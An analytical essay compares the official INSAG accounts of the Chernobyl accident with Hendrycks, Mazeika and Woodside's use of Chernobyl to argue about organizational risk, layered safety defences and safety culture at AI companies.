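# Chernobyl as an analogy for organizational risk and safety culture in AI

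## What happened at Chernobyl and how the official explanation changed

AI safety researchers cite the Chernobyl disaster because it looks like a catastrophe that an organization brought on itself, with no enemy or malice involved. At 01:23 on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its safety equipment.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published two explanations of the accident, both by its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). They agree on most of the events but differ sharply on who was to blame. The group wrote the first, *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986, known as INSAG-1), in one week, straight after a meeting in Vienna at which Soviet experts presented their account. Six years later it revised its view in *The Chernobyl Accident*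 (1992, known as INSAG-7). That volume also reprints a 1991 investigation by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, who compiled a timed chronology from the plant's logs and computer records.

### The test

A nuclear plant needs electricity to cool its reactor. If the outside supply fails, diesel generators take over, but they need time to start. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor, a Soviet type called the RBMK, proposed using the plant's turbine to power the coolant pumps until the diesels were running. A heavy turbine keeps spinning after its steam stops, and it might generate enough current to run the pumps for 40 or 50 seconds.

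Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 before anyone had shown that its turbine, while slowing down after a power loss, could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. Earlier tests at the plant had failed because the voltage dropped too fast, and in April 1986 the staff wanted to try a new voltage regulator just before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. They regarded the test as purely electrical, and electrical specialists led it. According to INSAG-1, the staff went ahead without formal approval from the plant's safety group. Shteynberg's commission pointed out that Soviet rules did not require them to ask the reactor's designers or the nuclear regulator.

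### The night of 25–26 April

The operators began to lower the reactor's power at about 01:00 on 25 April. Full power was 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat, and the test was planned for 700 to 1,000 MW. By early afternoon they were at half power. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme instructed, and the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone. The reactor stayed at half power for about nine hours, until 23:10, so a night shift had to run a test planned for the daytime. The AI researchers Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside later highlighted this change.

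At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 MW, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power fell to 30 MW. In 1986 the advisory group attributed this to operator error. By 1992 it was less sure. Shteynberg's commission could not establish the cause, and Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, told the group that the control system had not worked properly.

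Whatever its cause, the collapse in power led xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons, to build up in the reactor. A working reactor constantly produces and destroys xenon-135, but after a sudden drop in power, production exceeds destruction for some hours and the buildup suppresses the reaction. To raise the power again, the operators had to withdraw control rods, which absorb neutrons to limit the reaction. By about 01:00 they had steadied the power at 200 MW, less than a third of the planned minimum, and could get it no higher. They decided to run the test anyway. They then switched on two more coolant pumps, as the test programme required. This put more water in the core and, according to the 1986 account, forced them to withdraw still more rods.

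At 01:23:04 they closed the steam valves and the test began. Four of the eight pumps slowed down with the turbine. For the next half-minute, the commission found, nothing on the instruments called for any intervention. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the emergency shutdown button. Nobody has established why. (In 1986 the group wrote that the power had already begun to climb and that the shift foreman ordered the shutdown. The commission found no such rise in the records.)

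Three seconds after the button was pressed, the instruments showed power above 530 MW and rising fast. Six seconds later, they registered rising pressure around the core, the sign of a ruptured fuel channel. In the log entry for 01:24, an operator recorded severe shocks and control rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom. Steam lifted the reactor's cover plate, which severed the remaining fuel channels. Two or three seconds later, a second explosion threw hot pieces of the core out of the building. INSAG-1 records 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency responders. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands, depending largely on which populations they cover.

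### Why the shutdown made things worse

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases more neutrons. Reactivity measures whether this chain reaction is growing or dying out. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

Two design flaws in the RBMK matter here. The first is that boiling water in the core could speed up the reaction. Neutrons have to slow down before they split uranium efficiently, and in an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow them. Water carries heat out of the core and absorbs some neutrons on the way. When the water boils, the steam that replaces it absorbs far fewer, while the graphite keeps slowing the rest. The reaction speeds up, which makes more steam, which speeds it up again. Engineers call steam bubbles voids and call this property a positive void coefficient. At high power, hotter fuel damped the reaction enough to keep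 the steam effect in check. Below about 20% of full power, or some 640 MW, the steam effect was stronger, and the reactor was running at 200 MW.

Physicists compare reactivity with β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay after an atom splits. While reactivity stays below β, the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, which gives machines and people time to respond. Above β, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply within a fraction of a second. The designers had calculated that a complete loss of cooling water would first add about 2β of reactivity, but that the effect would then turn negative and the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations made in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave an increase of 5β and no self-shutdown.

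The other flaw was in the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part to keep water out of the channel when the rod was raised. The graphite was shorter than the core, so 1.25 metres of water remained beneath it when the rod was fully raised. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core accelerated for the first seconds of a shutdown. The absorbing part was still descending from above, and the rod took 18 seconds to insert fully.

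With enough rods already partly inserted, this hardly mattered. Operators counted the reserve as an "operating reactivity margin", expressed as a number of equivalent control rods in the core. Calculations after the accident showed what the margin did to the shutdown system:

- at about 30 rods, pressing the button strongly suppressed the reaction;
- at about 15 rods, it took away less than 1β in the first six seconds;
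- at 7 rods, it *added* reactivity for the first eight seconds.

Just before the test the margin stood at 8.

Shteynberg's commission concluded from this that pressing the shutdown button started the accident. The advisory group thought the rods were probably decisive, but it left open what began the surge, since slowing pumps and growing steam also added reactivity. The institute that had designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have done enough damage and that some further disturbance must have contributed. The commission rejected this, partly because small changes in the starting data changed the results so much. That sensitivity also makes it harder to show that the rods were enough, and the exact trigger may never be settled. The advisory group thought the trigger hardly mattered, because any of several weaknesses could have set off much the same accident.

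### What the operators did not know

The operating rules required a shutdown if the margin fell to 15 rods. The staff broke this rule for several hours on 25 April and again during the night, but they thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread across a very large core. Nobody had told them that below the limit the emergency shutdown might raise the power instead of lowering it.

The operators also could not easily read the reactivity margin. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each value. In 1986 the advisory group wrote that the operator had received a clear warning in a computer printout moments before the test and carried on regardless. But according to the commission, the control room never had that result. Specialists worked out the figure of 8 rods after the accident, at another power station, from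 a magnetic tape. By 1992 the group accepted that the operator probably did not know the margin during the critical part of the test.

Start-up experiments in late 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, had already shown that the control rods could add reactivity as they were inserted. That December, the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science of the RBMK, warned in a letter that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The limit never reached the operating instructions, and INSAG-7 says that "apparently the matter was forgotten". A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type had also pointed to the steam problem, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned its cause.

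### From rule-breaking to design

The Soviet delegation told the Vienna meeting that the accident came from an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. The advisory group found this plausible and did not try to develop other explanations, though it warned that its report, INSAG-1, was written so quickly that it would surely contain errors. The Soviet account left out the flaw in the control rods, and in 1992 the advisory group wrote that INSAG-1 would have been different if the group had known about the flaw.

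The omitted information was already available in Moscow. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director that the reactor's design was at fault, not the operators. He then wrote to the country's leaders. In June, a Soviet scientific council under the same director heard calculations that also pointed to the design, but the council attributed the accident to personnel error.

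In INSAG-7 the group went back through its accusations one by one.

| What the operators did | Judgement in 1986 | Judgement in 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran the reactor below 700 MW | Procedures forbade it | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| Disconnected the emergency core cooling | A violation | The chief engineer could approve this, and did; it had no effect on the accident |
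| Blocked the automatic shutdown for loss of both turbines | A key violation: this shutdown "would have saved the reactor" | Procedures required the blocking at low power; the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Blocked the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | A serious violation | It did not happen, and rules would have allowed it |
| Ran all eight coolant pumps | A violation | No document forbade it, though the flow through some pumps was too high |
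| Kept too few control rods in the core | A violation | Still a violation, and more dangerous than the group had understood |

This is a long way from an acquittal. The group still considered critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". Its harshest words went to the decision to change the test on the spot, without approval, when the reactor was plainly not in the condition that the test required. Leaving the emergency cooling off for some 11 hours had not caused anything, but it suggested to the group that the staff took protection systems lightly. (Shteynberg's commission still counted the complete disconnection as a breach of the rules.)

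How much weight to give the operators' actions depends on two counterfactuals. The group argued that even if the rods had been sound, the operators had placed them so badly that the emergency protection would have been compromised. The commission described what could have happened if the operators had followed every rule. An ordinary automatic power reduction, starting from a permitted margin of 26 rods, could within about an hour have left the reactor at 200 to 300 MW with fewer than 15, and any attempt to shut it down from there could have ended the same way. The second case seems more telling because it requires no misconduct by the staff, and it supports the group's decision to put the reactor's physical characteristics first among the causes, though it does not excuse the improvised test.

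Some of the physics is still disputed. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, rejected the idea that the high coolant flow had made the reactor unstable by causing boiling to start at the very bottom of the core. He had a personal stake, since he had supervised the test and a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years for it.

### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from INSAG-1, which traced the accident to the "human element". It argued that written procedures and discipline would not be enough without a "nuclear safety culture", in which everyone at a plant stays alert to the possible consequences of departing from procedure. In 1986 this demand fell mainly on the people who ran the plant. The term has since come to be used more generally for the shared attitudes and practices that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety.

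By 1992 the advisory group had considerably widened its account of safety culture. It now held that safety culture starts with a country's laws and the attitudes of managers, and found it deficient throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, among designers, builders and regulators as well as operators. Shteynberg's commission gave some evidence for this. The designers had not listed the ways in which Unit 4 departed from Soviet safety rules, so nobody took measures to compensate for them, and the authorities still approved the design. Senior designers kept assuring people that the RBMK was extremely safe, which made those who ran it complacent. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety had been a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, and the advisory group judged the regulators too weak to counter pressure for production.

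## What Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue from Chernobyl

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sort the ways AI could cause a catastrophe into four groups. People could misuse AI on purpose. Competition between companies or countries could push them into deploying unsafe systems, which the paper calls an AI race. An AI could pursue goals of its own that nobody can control. Or an organization could cause a catastrophe by accident, through its own procedures, structure and habits. The paper calls this organizational risk and uses Chernobyl as an example that applies to AI companies, citing INSAG-7 for its account of the accident.

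Other people use the name differently. In November 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* that he meant an AI-powered attack that knocks out power or the financial system and makes world leaders take notice. Hinton was forecasting a shocking event, not drawing a particular lesson about how organizations fail.

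### The argument step by step

The authors do not number their premises, but the argument is easier to test that way:

1. Capable organizations have caused catastrophes by accident, when nobody intended harm and there was little competition.
2. Nuclear reactors rest on well-understood theory, engineers stress-test their components, and the industry has strict standards. Reactors still have accidents.
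3. AI developers understand their systems much less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors, and their industry's standards are much looser.
4. So AI developers should expect accidents, even if nobody means harm and nobody is racing.
5. Some AI accidents could be catastrophic.
6. The way people run an organization affects whether an accident grows into a catastrophe.
7. So AI developers should organize to stop accidents from becoming catastrophes, as well as trying to have fewer of them.

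The first premise needs only one good example, so it could still hold if two of the Overview's three main examples failed. One of the three is Chernobyl. Another is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded about 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing everyone on board, when the space race between the US and the USSR had largely faded. The third is the escape of anthrax spores from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside attribute the escape to a procedural failure and poor maintenance, at a state facility that faced no significant competition.

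Premises 2 and 3 work by comparison. If accidents happen where the theory is solid, they should be even more likely where it is poorly understood, as in deep learning, the method behind current AI. Even developers cannot see clearly how their models work, and they often struggle to explain why a design choice succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect accidents because models can gain abilities during training that nobody planned or predicted, and because serious flaws can stay hidden for a long time. For example, KataGo, a Go-playing program that normally beats strong human players easily, turned out to have a weakness that let amateurs defeat it consistently.

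This comparison supports premise 4 better than premise 5. Poor understanding makes accidents more likely, but it doesn't by itself make them large. For example, nobody fully understands a neural network that filters spam, but its failures do little harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside make separate points about the size of the harm. Anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it, so a developer could hardly recall one that had leaked. Researchers also sometimes train a model to be harmful on purpose to find out how dangerous it could become, much as virologists modify viruses, and the result might be considerably worse than they expected.

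### Two uses of Chernobyl

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside discuss Chernobyl in two passages, for different purposes. The first uses it as an example of a catastrophe that happened without outside pressure. They describe a state-run project, free of international competition, where an inadequately prepared night shift mishandled a safety test.

Competition did not cause the Chernobyl disaster, so Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside can use it to separate organizational risk from the risk of an AI race. They can argue that a single developer with no rivals would still be dangerous if its organization were weak. If competition had caused the disaster, the natural remedies would be the ones they propose for a race, which are regulation, agreements between countries and perhaps public control of general-purpose AI. An agreement to slow down would not remove the danger of a weak organization, though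 it might give developers more time to deal with it.

They accept that the two risks can combine in practice. Later in the Overview, they imagine a company that saves money on information security because of competition, and one of its AI systems leaks as a result. *AI Risk*, a short public summary from the Center for AI Safety, where all three authors worked, warns of catastrophic accidents at AI developers "particularly if they prioritize profits over safety". Their claim must therefore be that competition makes organizational risk worse but is not necessary for it.

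The second passage is about a "questioning attitude", the habit of continually challenging current conditions and activities to find discrepancies that might lead to errors. Here the authors do mention the reactor's design, writing that the safety measures at Chernobyl failed to address design flaws and badly prepared operating procedures. They add that people who questioned the reactor's safety during the test might have prevented the explosion. This argument does not depend on competition and would apply just as well to a private plant under time pressure. But it does require that someone was in a position to ask the right question and get a useful answer, and the authors don't say who.

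### Two AI examples

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a real example from OpenAI, where researchers training a model to give helpful, uplifting responses accidentally reversed the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. The model then produced "hate-filled and sexually explicit text" overnight, and nobody stopped it.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the original account. They were training language models on human judgements: people rated samples of text, and training pushed the model toward text that would rate well. The bug pushed it toward text that would rate badly. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that keeps a model close to natural language, and the result was fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model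 soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the starting point. The researchers were asleep and noticed only once training had finished. (They describe the text as negative in sentiment and sexually explicit, not as hateful.)

They report no harm from the episode, so it is evidence that accidents happen in AI development, not that they are catastrophic. It is still a good example of organizational risk. The bug was a slip that any team might make. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop production, so that any rater could have halted the training. Giving raters that authority would help against bugs that nobody has thought of yet.

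The other example is a fictional company whose chief risk officer, hired only to satisfy regulators, warns that its next model could make hacking much easier. The other executives are unconcerned, one of them points out that competitors do less, and the officer reluctantly signs off. An inexperienced hacker then uses the model to attack a large bank and gets further than any hacker before. The company fixes that problem and plans a larger model. When the officer objects, the chief executive answers that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns and, because of a non-disparagement agreement, says nothing in public. A more agreeable successor approves the plan, and terrorists use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

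This example mixes organizational risk with some other risks, since an executive appeals to the competition and terrorists do the final damage. It seems more useful as a warning about the paper's own remedies. The company has a risk officer who must approve its plans, but this makes no difference because everyone else treats safety as a formality.

### Inevitable accidents and reliable organizations

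The argument draws on two conflicting bodies of research. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts interact in too many ways for anyone to foresee and trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed valve positions in the emergency water supply, and the operators did not notice that a critical valve was shut. Perrow thought that good management could not eliminate accidents like this, and that extra safety devices might even cause new ones by adding interactions.

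Other researchers pointed to what they call high reliability organizations, which run complex, hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. Their examples include air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook that reuses much of the Overview, describes five features of such organizations. Staff report and study mistakes and near misses, distrust simple explanations of what went wrong, watch closely how the system is running, and practise dealing with surprises. Anyone, however junior, can raise the alarm.

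If Perrow is right, an AI company cannot prevent all accidents through better organization, and premise 6 looks doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that accidents will happen and ask organizations to keep them from cascading into catastrophes. This answer is reasonable but partial, because small accidents are especially likely to grow in a tightly coupled system. It works better combined with their recommendation of "loose coupling", which means dividing a system so that a failure in one part is less likely to bring down the rest.

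They also write that the practices of high reliability organizations "are not a panacea" and that AI developers will have to go beyond them. In the textbook, Hendrycks discusses why these practices may not transfer. Operators in the classic examples know their technology almost completely, and their procedures have barely changed for decades, so they have had time to learn from errors. Safety is also central to their work. An airline with a poor safety record would soon have no business, whereas for many companies safety measures mainly cost money. Some of the examples may not be tightly coupled either. Air traffic controllers, for example, schedule extra time between landings, which leaves room for delays and corrections.

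Premise 3, that AI developers understand their systems poorly, creates a problem for the whole argument. Poor understanding makes accidents more likely, but it also makes habits from well-understood industries less likely to contain them. The less developers understand, the less one can expect from premise 6, at least until they find safety practices that work without such knowledge. Hendrycks leaves the wider dispute open. Some supposedly reliable organizations have had several near misses, and they may have avoided accidents through luck or because their precautions worked.

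### What the authors want AI companies to do

Several of the remedies in the Overview shift the burden of proof. Companies should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety before they train or deploy a model. This would include predictions of what the model will be able to do, plans for monitoring, deployment and security, and evidence that the company makes decisions in a sound way. It would not be enough that nobody had found a problem. (Under a rule like this, Chernobyl's Unit 4 could not have gone into service with its turbine backup still unproven.)

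Companies should also hire outside "red teams" to look for dangers, and release models in stages so that they can fix failures before they cause widespread harm. A chief risk officer should assess risks and review decisions to train or deploy models, so that these decisions do not depend on the chief executive's whims. An internal audit team should check how well the company manages risk and report directly to the board. This last proposal is probably the most relevant to the story of the overruled officer, in which nobody above the chief executive seems to hear the warnings.

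Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that at least 30 percent of a company's research scientists should work on safety, though they don't derive the figure. By the count they cite, researchers were publishing fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every one on safety. A lot depends on what counts as safety research. Training a model to please its users, for instance, makes it less likely to produce toxic language but also more capable in general. They argue that research reduces overall risk only if it improves safety *relative* to general capabilities. They also warn against "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety or passes off other work as safety work. A company could reach 30 percent by relabeling work its scientists already do.

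### Layers of defence

None of these measures is reliable on its own, so Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommend using many at once. They illustrate this with the Swiss cheese model, in which each safety measure is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Their slices for AI include safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency.

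Some invented numbers show why this is attractive. Suppose a company has four layers of defence, and each one misses 1 dangerous failure in 10. If the layers work independently, the chance that a failure gets past all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. That is very good for four mediocre defences.

Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a shared cause that disables all four, such as managers cutting every check short to meet a launch date. The chance becomes

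0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 in 100. This is a hundred times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A fifth layer with the same vulnerability would hardly change the result, while halving the chance of the shared cause would nearly halve it.

In the textbook, Hendrycks reasons much as in the first calculation. He thinks it is often reasonable to assume that a new layer removes about 90 percent of the remaining risk. His three examples of such layers are training a model to reject harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and monitoring it for bad behaviour. Under his assumption, the three together would let through 1 case in 1,000.

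However, the holes are not random. Requests that get past the first layer tend to be unusual or well disguised, so the next layer may well miss them too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the two extremes. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, they would all fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, and one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. One of the conditions is that developers are unwilling or unable to make the sacrifices that safety requires, such as accepting a less capable system. The analysis is theoretical, so it can't show where real AI companies fall between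 the extremes.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They recommend layers of defense with different strengths and weaknesses, and they mention elsewhere that correlated failures can turn seemingly harmless errors into catastrophes. But they count safety culture as one layer among several, when it is hardly independent of the others. A company that takes safety lightly will probably do its red teaming and monitoring badly too. The Swiss cheese model also doesn't account for a layer that does harm, as Chernobyl's emergency shutdown probably did.

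### The textbook and its review question

Hendrycks reprinted the Overview's discussion of organizational risk almost word for word in a chapter of the textbook. He kept both Chernobyl passages and the story of the risk officer but left the list of remedies out of the chapter.

Hendrycks's later chapter on safety engineering is more cautious. He writes that people in the field largely consider the Swiss cheese model and similar approaches "overly simplistic and outdated", because they look for a chain of events that starts with a failed component or a human error. Accidents can also happen when every component works as intended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because sensors in its legs registered a landing when the legs unfolded, and the software switched off the thrusters too early. Hendrycks favours models that cover the whole system of people and technology, including company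 management, regulators and government. He also warns against anchoring on the specific safety methods of rockets or power plants. Citing Chernobyl is consistent with that warning if the lesson is about how organizations behave, not how engineers make reactors safe.

The textbook's website has a much shorter version, in a review question on its page *Organizational Risks*. Readers have to name two catastrophic accidents that happened without competitive pressure or malicious intent. The model answer is Challenger and Chernobyl, with the explanation that Chernobyl "happened due to poor safety protocols and an inadequately prepared crew". This explanation leaves out the reactor's design flaws, which the printed chapter mentions, and is close to the one that the IAEA's advisory group accepted in 1986 and revised in 1992.

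## Whether the history supports the lesson

The Overview cites the IAEA's 1992 report on Chernobyl, but the Overview's main sentence on the accident describes an unprepared night shift mishandling a test, which is closer to the 1986 report. Its argument doesn't quite fit the record in other places either. These mismatches emerge from comparing the Overview with investigations of the accident and with general research on accidents, most of it older than the Overview.

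### Operators or design

In 1992 the IAEA's advisory group blamed the reactor's design as well as the staff, and put the design first. The Overview's main sentence covers only the staff's part.

The crew can fairly be called inadequately prepared, but it is unclear what better preparation would have involved. At low power the operators had to rely mainly on experience and intuition, because the detectors outside the core could not show how power was spread within it. They might have to make as many as 1,000 adjustments an hour, and they had little or no experience of a reactor in this state. They used the same rods to regulate power and to stop the reactor in an emergency, and the rods' positions also determined how strongly steam affected the reaction. These purposes conflicted when nearly all the rods were withdrawn. The group found that the operating procedures were not satisfactorily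 based on safety analysis. More training would not have helped much unless the designers had first done that analysis and shared it.

Blaming the operators also suited other people. Perrow observes in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that investigators generally blame operators first, which implies that a system needs better-trained operators rather than an overhaul. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear spokesmen needing to reassure their own public after Chernobyl stressed how different the Soviet reactor was, but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had no such motive. They want to change whole organizations, so an account centred on the crew makes their case weaker than it could be.

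They do have a good defence. Their later passage mentions design flaws and badly prepared procedures, and calling the crew "unprepared" arguably blames whoever should have prepared them. More importantly, a design flaw can be an organizational failure. The advisory group thought it "reprehensible" that people had known about the problem with the control rods for so long without fixing it, and its later account of safety culture covered designers and regulators too. So the organizational lesson still holds after the change from INSAG-1 to INSAG-7, but it now applies mostly to people outside the control room.

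The Overview suggests that a questioning attitude during the test might have prevented the explosion, and the advisory group partly agreed. It wrote that when the crew could not get the power back up to 700 MW, they "did not stop and think", and that they should have halted the test while someone evaluated the changes. But halting the test would not have made the reactor safe. With so few rods in the core, a cautious operator who pressed the emergency button could have set off the same surge.

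The designers who learned about the rods in 1983 were in a much better position to ask questions than the operators. They had test results and more than two years, and they were not running an unstable reactor. The IAEA's group was confident that an independent technical review would have exposed the design's deficiencies. This supports having outsiders check designs as well as encouraging staff to be curious.

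### Pressure without rivals

The Overview also presents Chernobyl as an accident that happened without international competition, but pressure can come from other sources. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, uses Chernobyl as an example of a "permanent rush culture". Citing a 2016 study by Chernov and Sornette, Kroll and colleagues write that the Politburo demanded faster construction of nuclear plants to meet urgent energy needs, and that the constant haste led the industry to ignore hazards and design flaws. They also criticize Hendrycks, but over a 2021 paper and on a different point, whether AI is too novel for established safety methods.

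Kroll and colleagues also attribute the test's postponement to production pressure. They write that the plant kept generating so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. "End-of-quarter" looks like a slip, since the previous quarter had ended on 31 March, but the official chronology records the grid controller's request for a delay.

The delay moved the test to the night shift and changed the reactor's condition. The IAEA's group attributed the crew's failure to reach the planned power to the long run at half power and the steep fall that followed. So the unprepared night shift described in the Overview was running the test because the grid needed electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this detail to illustrate poor organization, but it illustrates production pressure equally well.

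The advisory group's remarks about "pressures for production" concern the Soviet regulatory system as a whole. They are not evidence that anyone told the crew to hurry that night, and the improvised change to the test was still the crew's own decision. The group regarded such pressure as inevitable at any plant, but found that the Soviet Union lacked a strong and independent regulator to counter it, with government backing and the power to enforce its rules.

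None of this contradicts the Overview's literal claim, which is about international competition. The advisory group did not suggest that a foreign rival was hurrying the plant. Chernobyl therefore still works as an example of a catastrophe without a race, but not of an organization that failed when it was under no pressure. This matters because a race is dangerous largely through its effect on schedules and safety margins, and a government's energy plan can have the same effect.

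In the Overview, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside suggest that general-purpose AI might come under public control as a remedy for racing, but Chernobyl was itself under public control. State ownership can remove commercial rivals, yet a ministry can demand output as insistently as shareholders do. It may also weaken oversight, because the same government then sets the targets, builds the system and inspects it.

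Public control in one country would not remove foreign rivals either. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank after the US Navy had dropped safety-critical work from an overhaul to get it back into service sooner. The Navy had no commercial competitors, but it faced the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

None of this shows that private ownership is safer. Perrow thinks production pressures have been growing because of global competition, privatization and deregulation. The Soviet Union was also an especially bad example of public control, since its regulator had little independence. A publicly owned AI developer with a strong outside regulator might do much better. The history suggests that the regulator's independence would matter at least as much as who owned the developer.

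### Normal accident or avoidable mistake

If Chernobyl was a normal accident in Perrow's sense, better organization could not have ruled it out. Perrow also calls these "system accidents", and in the purest cases there is no production pressure and nobody, from the designers to the operators, does anything seriously wrong. His model was Three Mile Island, where four failures combined. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone. The operators followed their training, which made things worse.

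Kroll and colleagues describe Chernobyl in much the same way. They write that investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure by the operators, and that the disaster came from interactions between parts working as the designers had imagined. They draw on a 2018 history by Serhii Plokhy and note that the operators insisted they had followed the rules.

The first half of this is reasonable. No broken part started the accident, as far as anyone knows, and the control rods moved as designed. The second half conflicts with the official record. The IAEA's group withdrew several of its accusations in 1992, but it still held that the staff had kept too few rods in the core and had changed the test without approval. A historian might argue that these departures were minor or understandable, but it is much harder to argue that there were none.

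Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that people often mistake disasters for freak events when the hazards were well known beforehand and nobody acted on them. That thesis fits the record better than this passage does, because it describes the control rods well.

Perrow himself does not consider Chernobyl a normal accident. He reviewed it in an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book, together with Challenger, the Bhopal chemical leak and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In the encyclopedia article, he writes that none of the four was truly a system accident. Designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes, and all four accidents were "clearly avoidable". The reviewer of the new edition in MIT Technology Review (2000), however, thought that the same four disasters had perfectly borne out his warnings about complexity.

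Perrow's classification seems right, though it depends partly on whose knowledge one considers. A shutdown button that might raise the power was, to the operators, the kind of incomprehensible interaction that his theory describes. But the designers knew of this effect and had failed to correct it, so the accident is hard to call unforeseeable.

This both supports and weakens the Overview's argument. It supports the argument because an avoidable accident is better evidence that organization matters. If the designers, managers and operators could have prevented the explosion by doing their jobs properly, it makes sense to ask how organizations get people to do that.

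The Overview's comparison with AI depends on accidents that happened despite solid theory and strict standards, and Chernobyl is a poor example of one. The IAEA's group concluded that the plant "fell well short" of the safety standards in force when it was designed, and that its safety analysis was inadequate. An accident at such a plant is weak evidence of how often accidents happen in a careful industry.

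Three Mile Island might be a better example, though an imperfect one. Much of the reactor core melted, but there was no disastrous release of radioactivity, so the accident was not a catastrophe. Perrow also remarks that even there, the company's staff did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

### What "safety culture" explains

The term "safety culture" has spread well beyond nuclear power. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the MIT sociologist Silbey found over 2,250 newspaper and academic articles that used it between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 references in the decade before. Silbey thinks most people who use the term misunderstand culture.

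Many engineers and management researchers treat safety culture as a set of measurable attitudes that cause people to behave safely. Researchers on high reliability organizations treat it more as a product of good organizational design. Silbey objects to both views. She sees culture as the whole web of meanings and practices within which people act, including their conflicts over what to do, and so argues that managers cannot adjust it to produce a predictable result. Kroll and colleagues summarize her objection by saying that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed.

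Her other objection is that talk about safety culture often ends up blaming the attitudes of the people with the least authority. In March 2005, for example, an accident at BP's Texas City oil refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP counted worker fatigue among the root causes. An independent panel pointed out that the workers were tired because management relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. Because its rate of individual injuries was falling, BP had also wrongly believed that the plant itself was becoming safer.

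Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about Chernobyl, using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a human operator can absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. The term fits the 1986 account very well but the 1992 account less well, because by then the IAEA's group had widened the idea of safety culture to include managers and a country's laws.

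But if safety culture is broad enough to include the law, the regulator, the designers, the managers and the operators, then "deficient safety culture" is close to saying that many people did their jobs badly. It also can't explain why this particular reactor exploded. The advisory group assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet nuclear plants, yet the others had no comparable disaster. A weak safety culture may therefore have been necessary for the disaster, but it was evidently not sufficient. Perrow makes the general complaint that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

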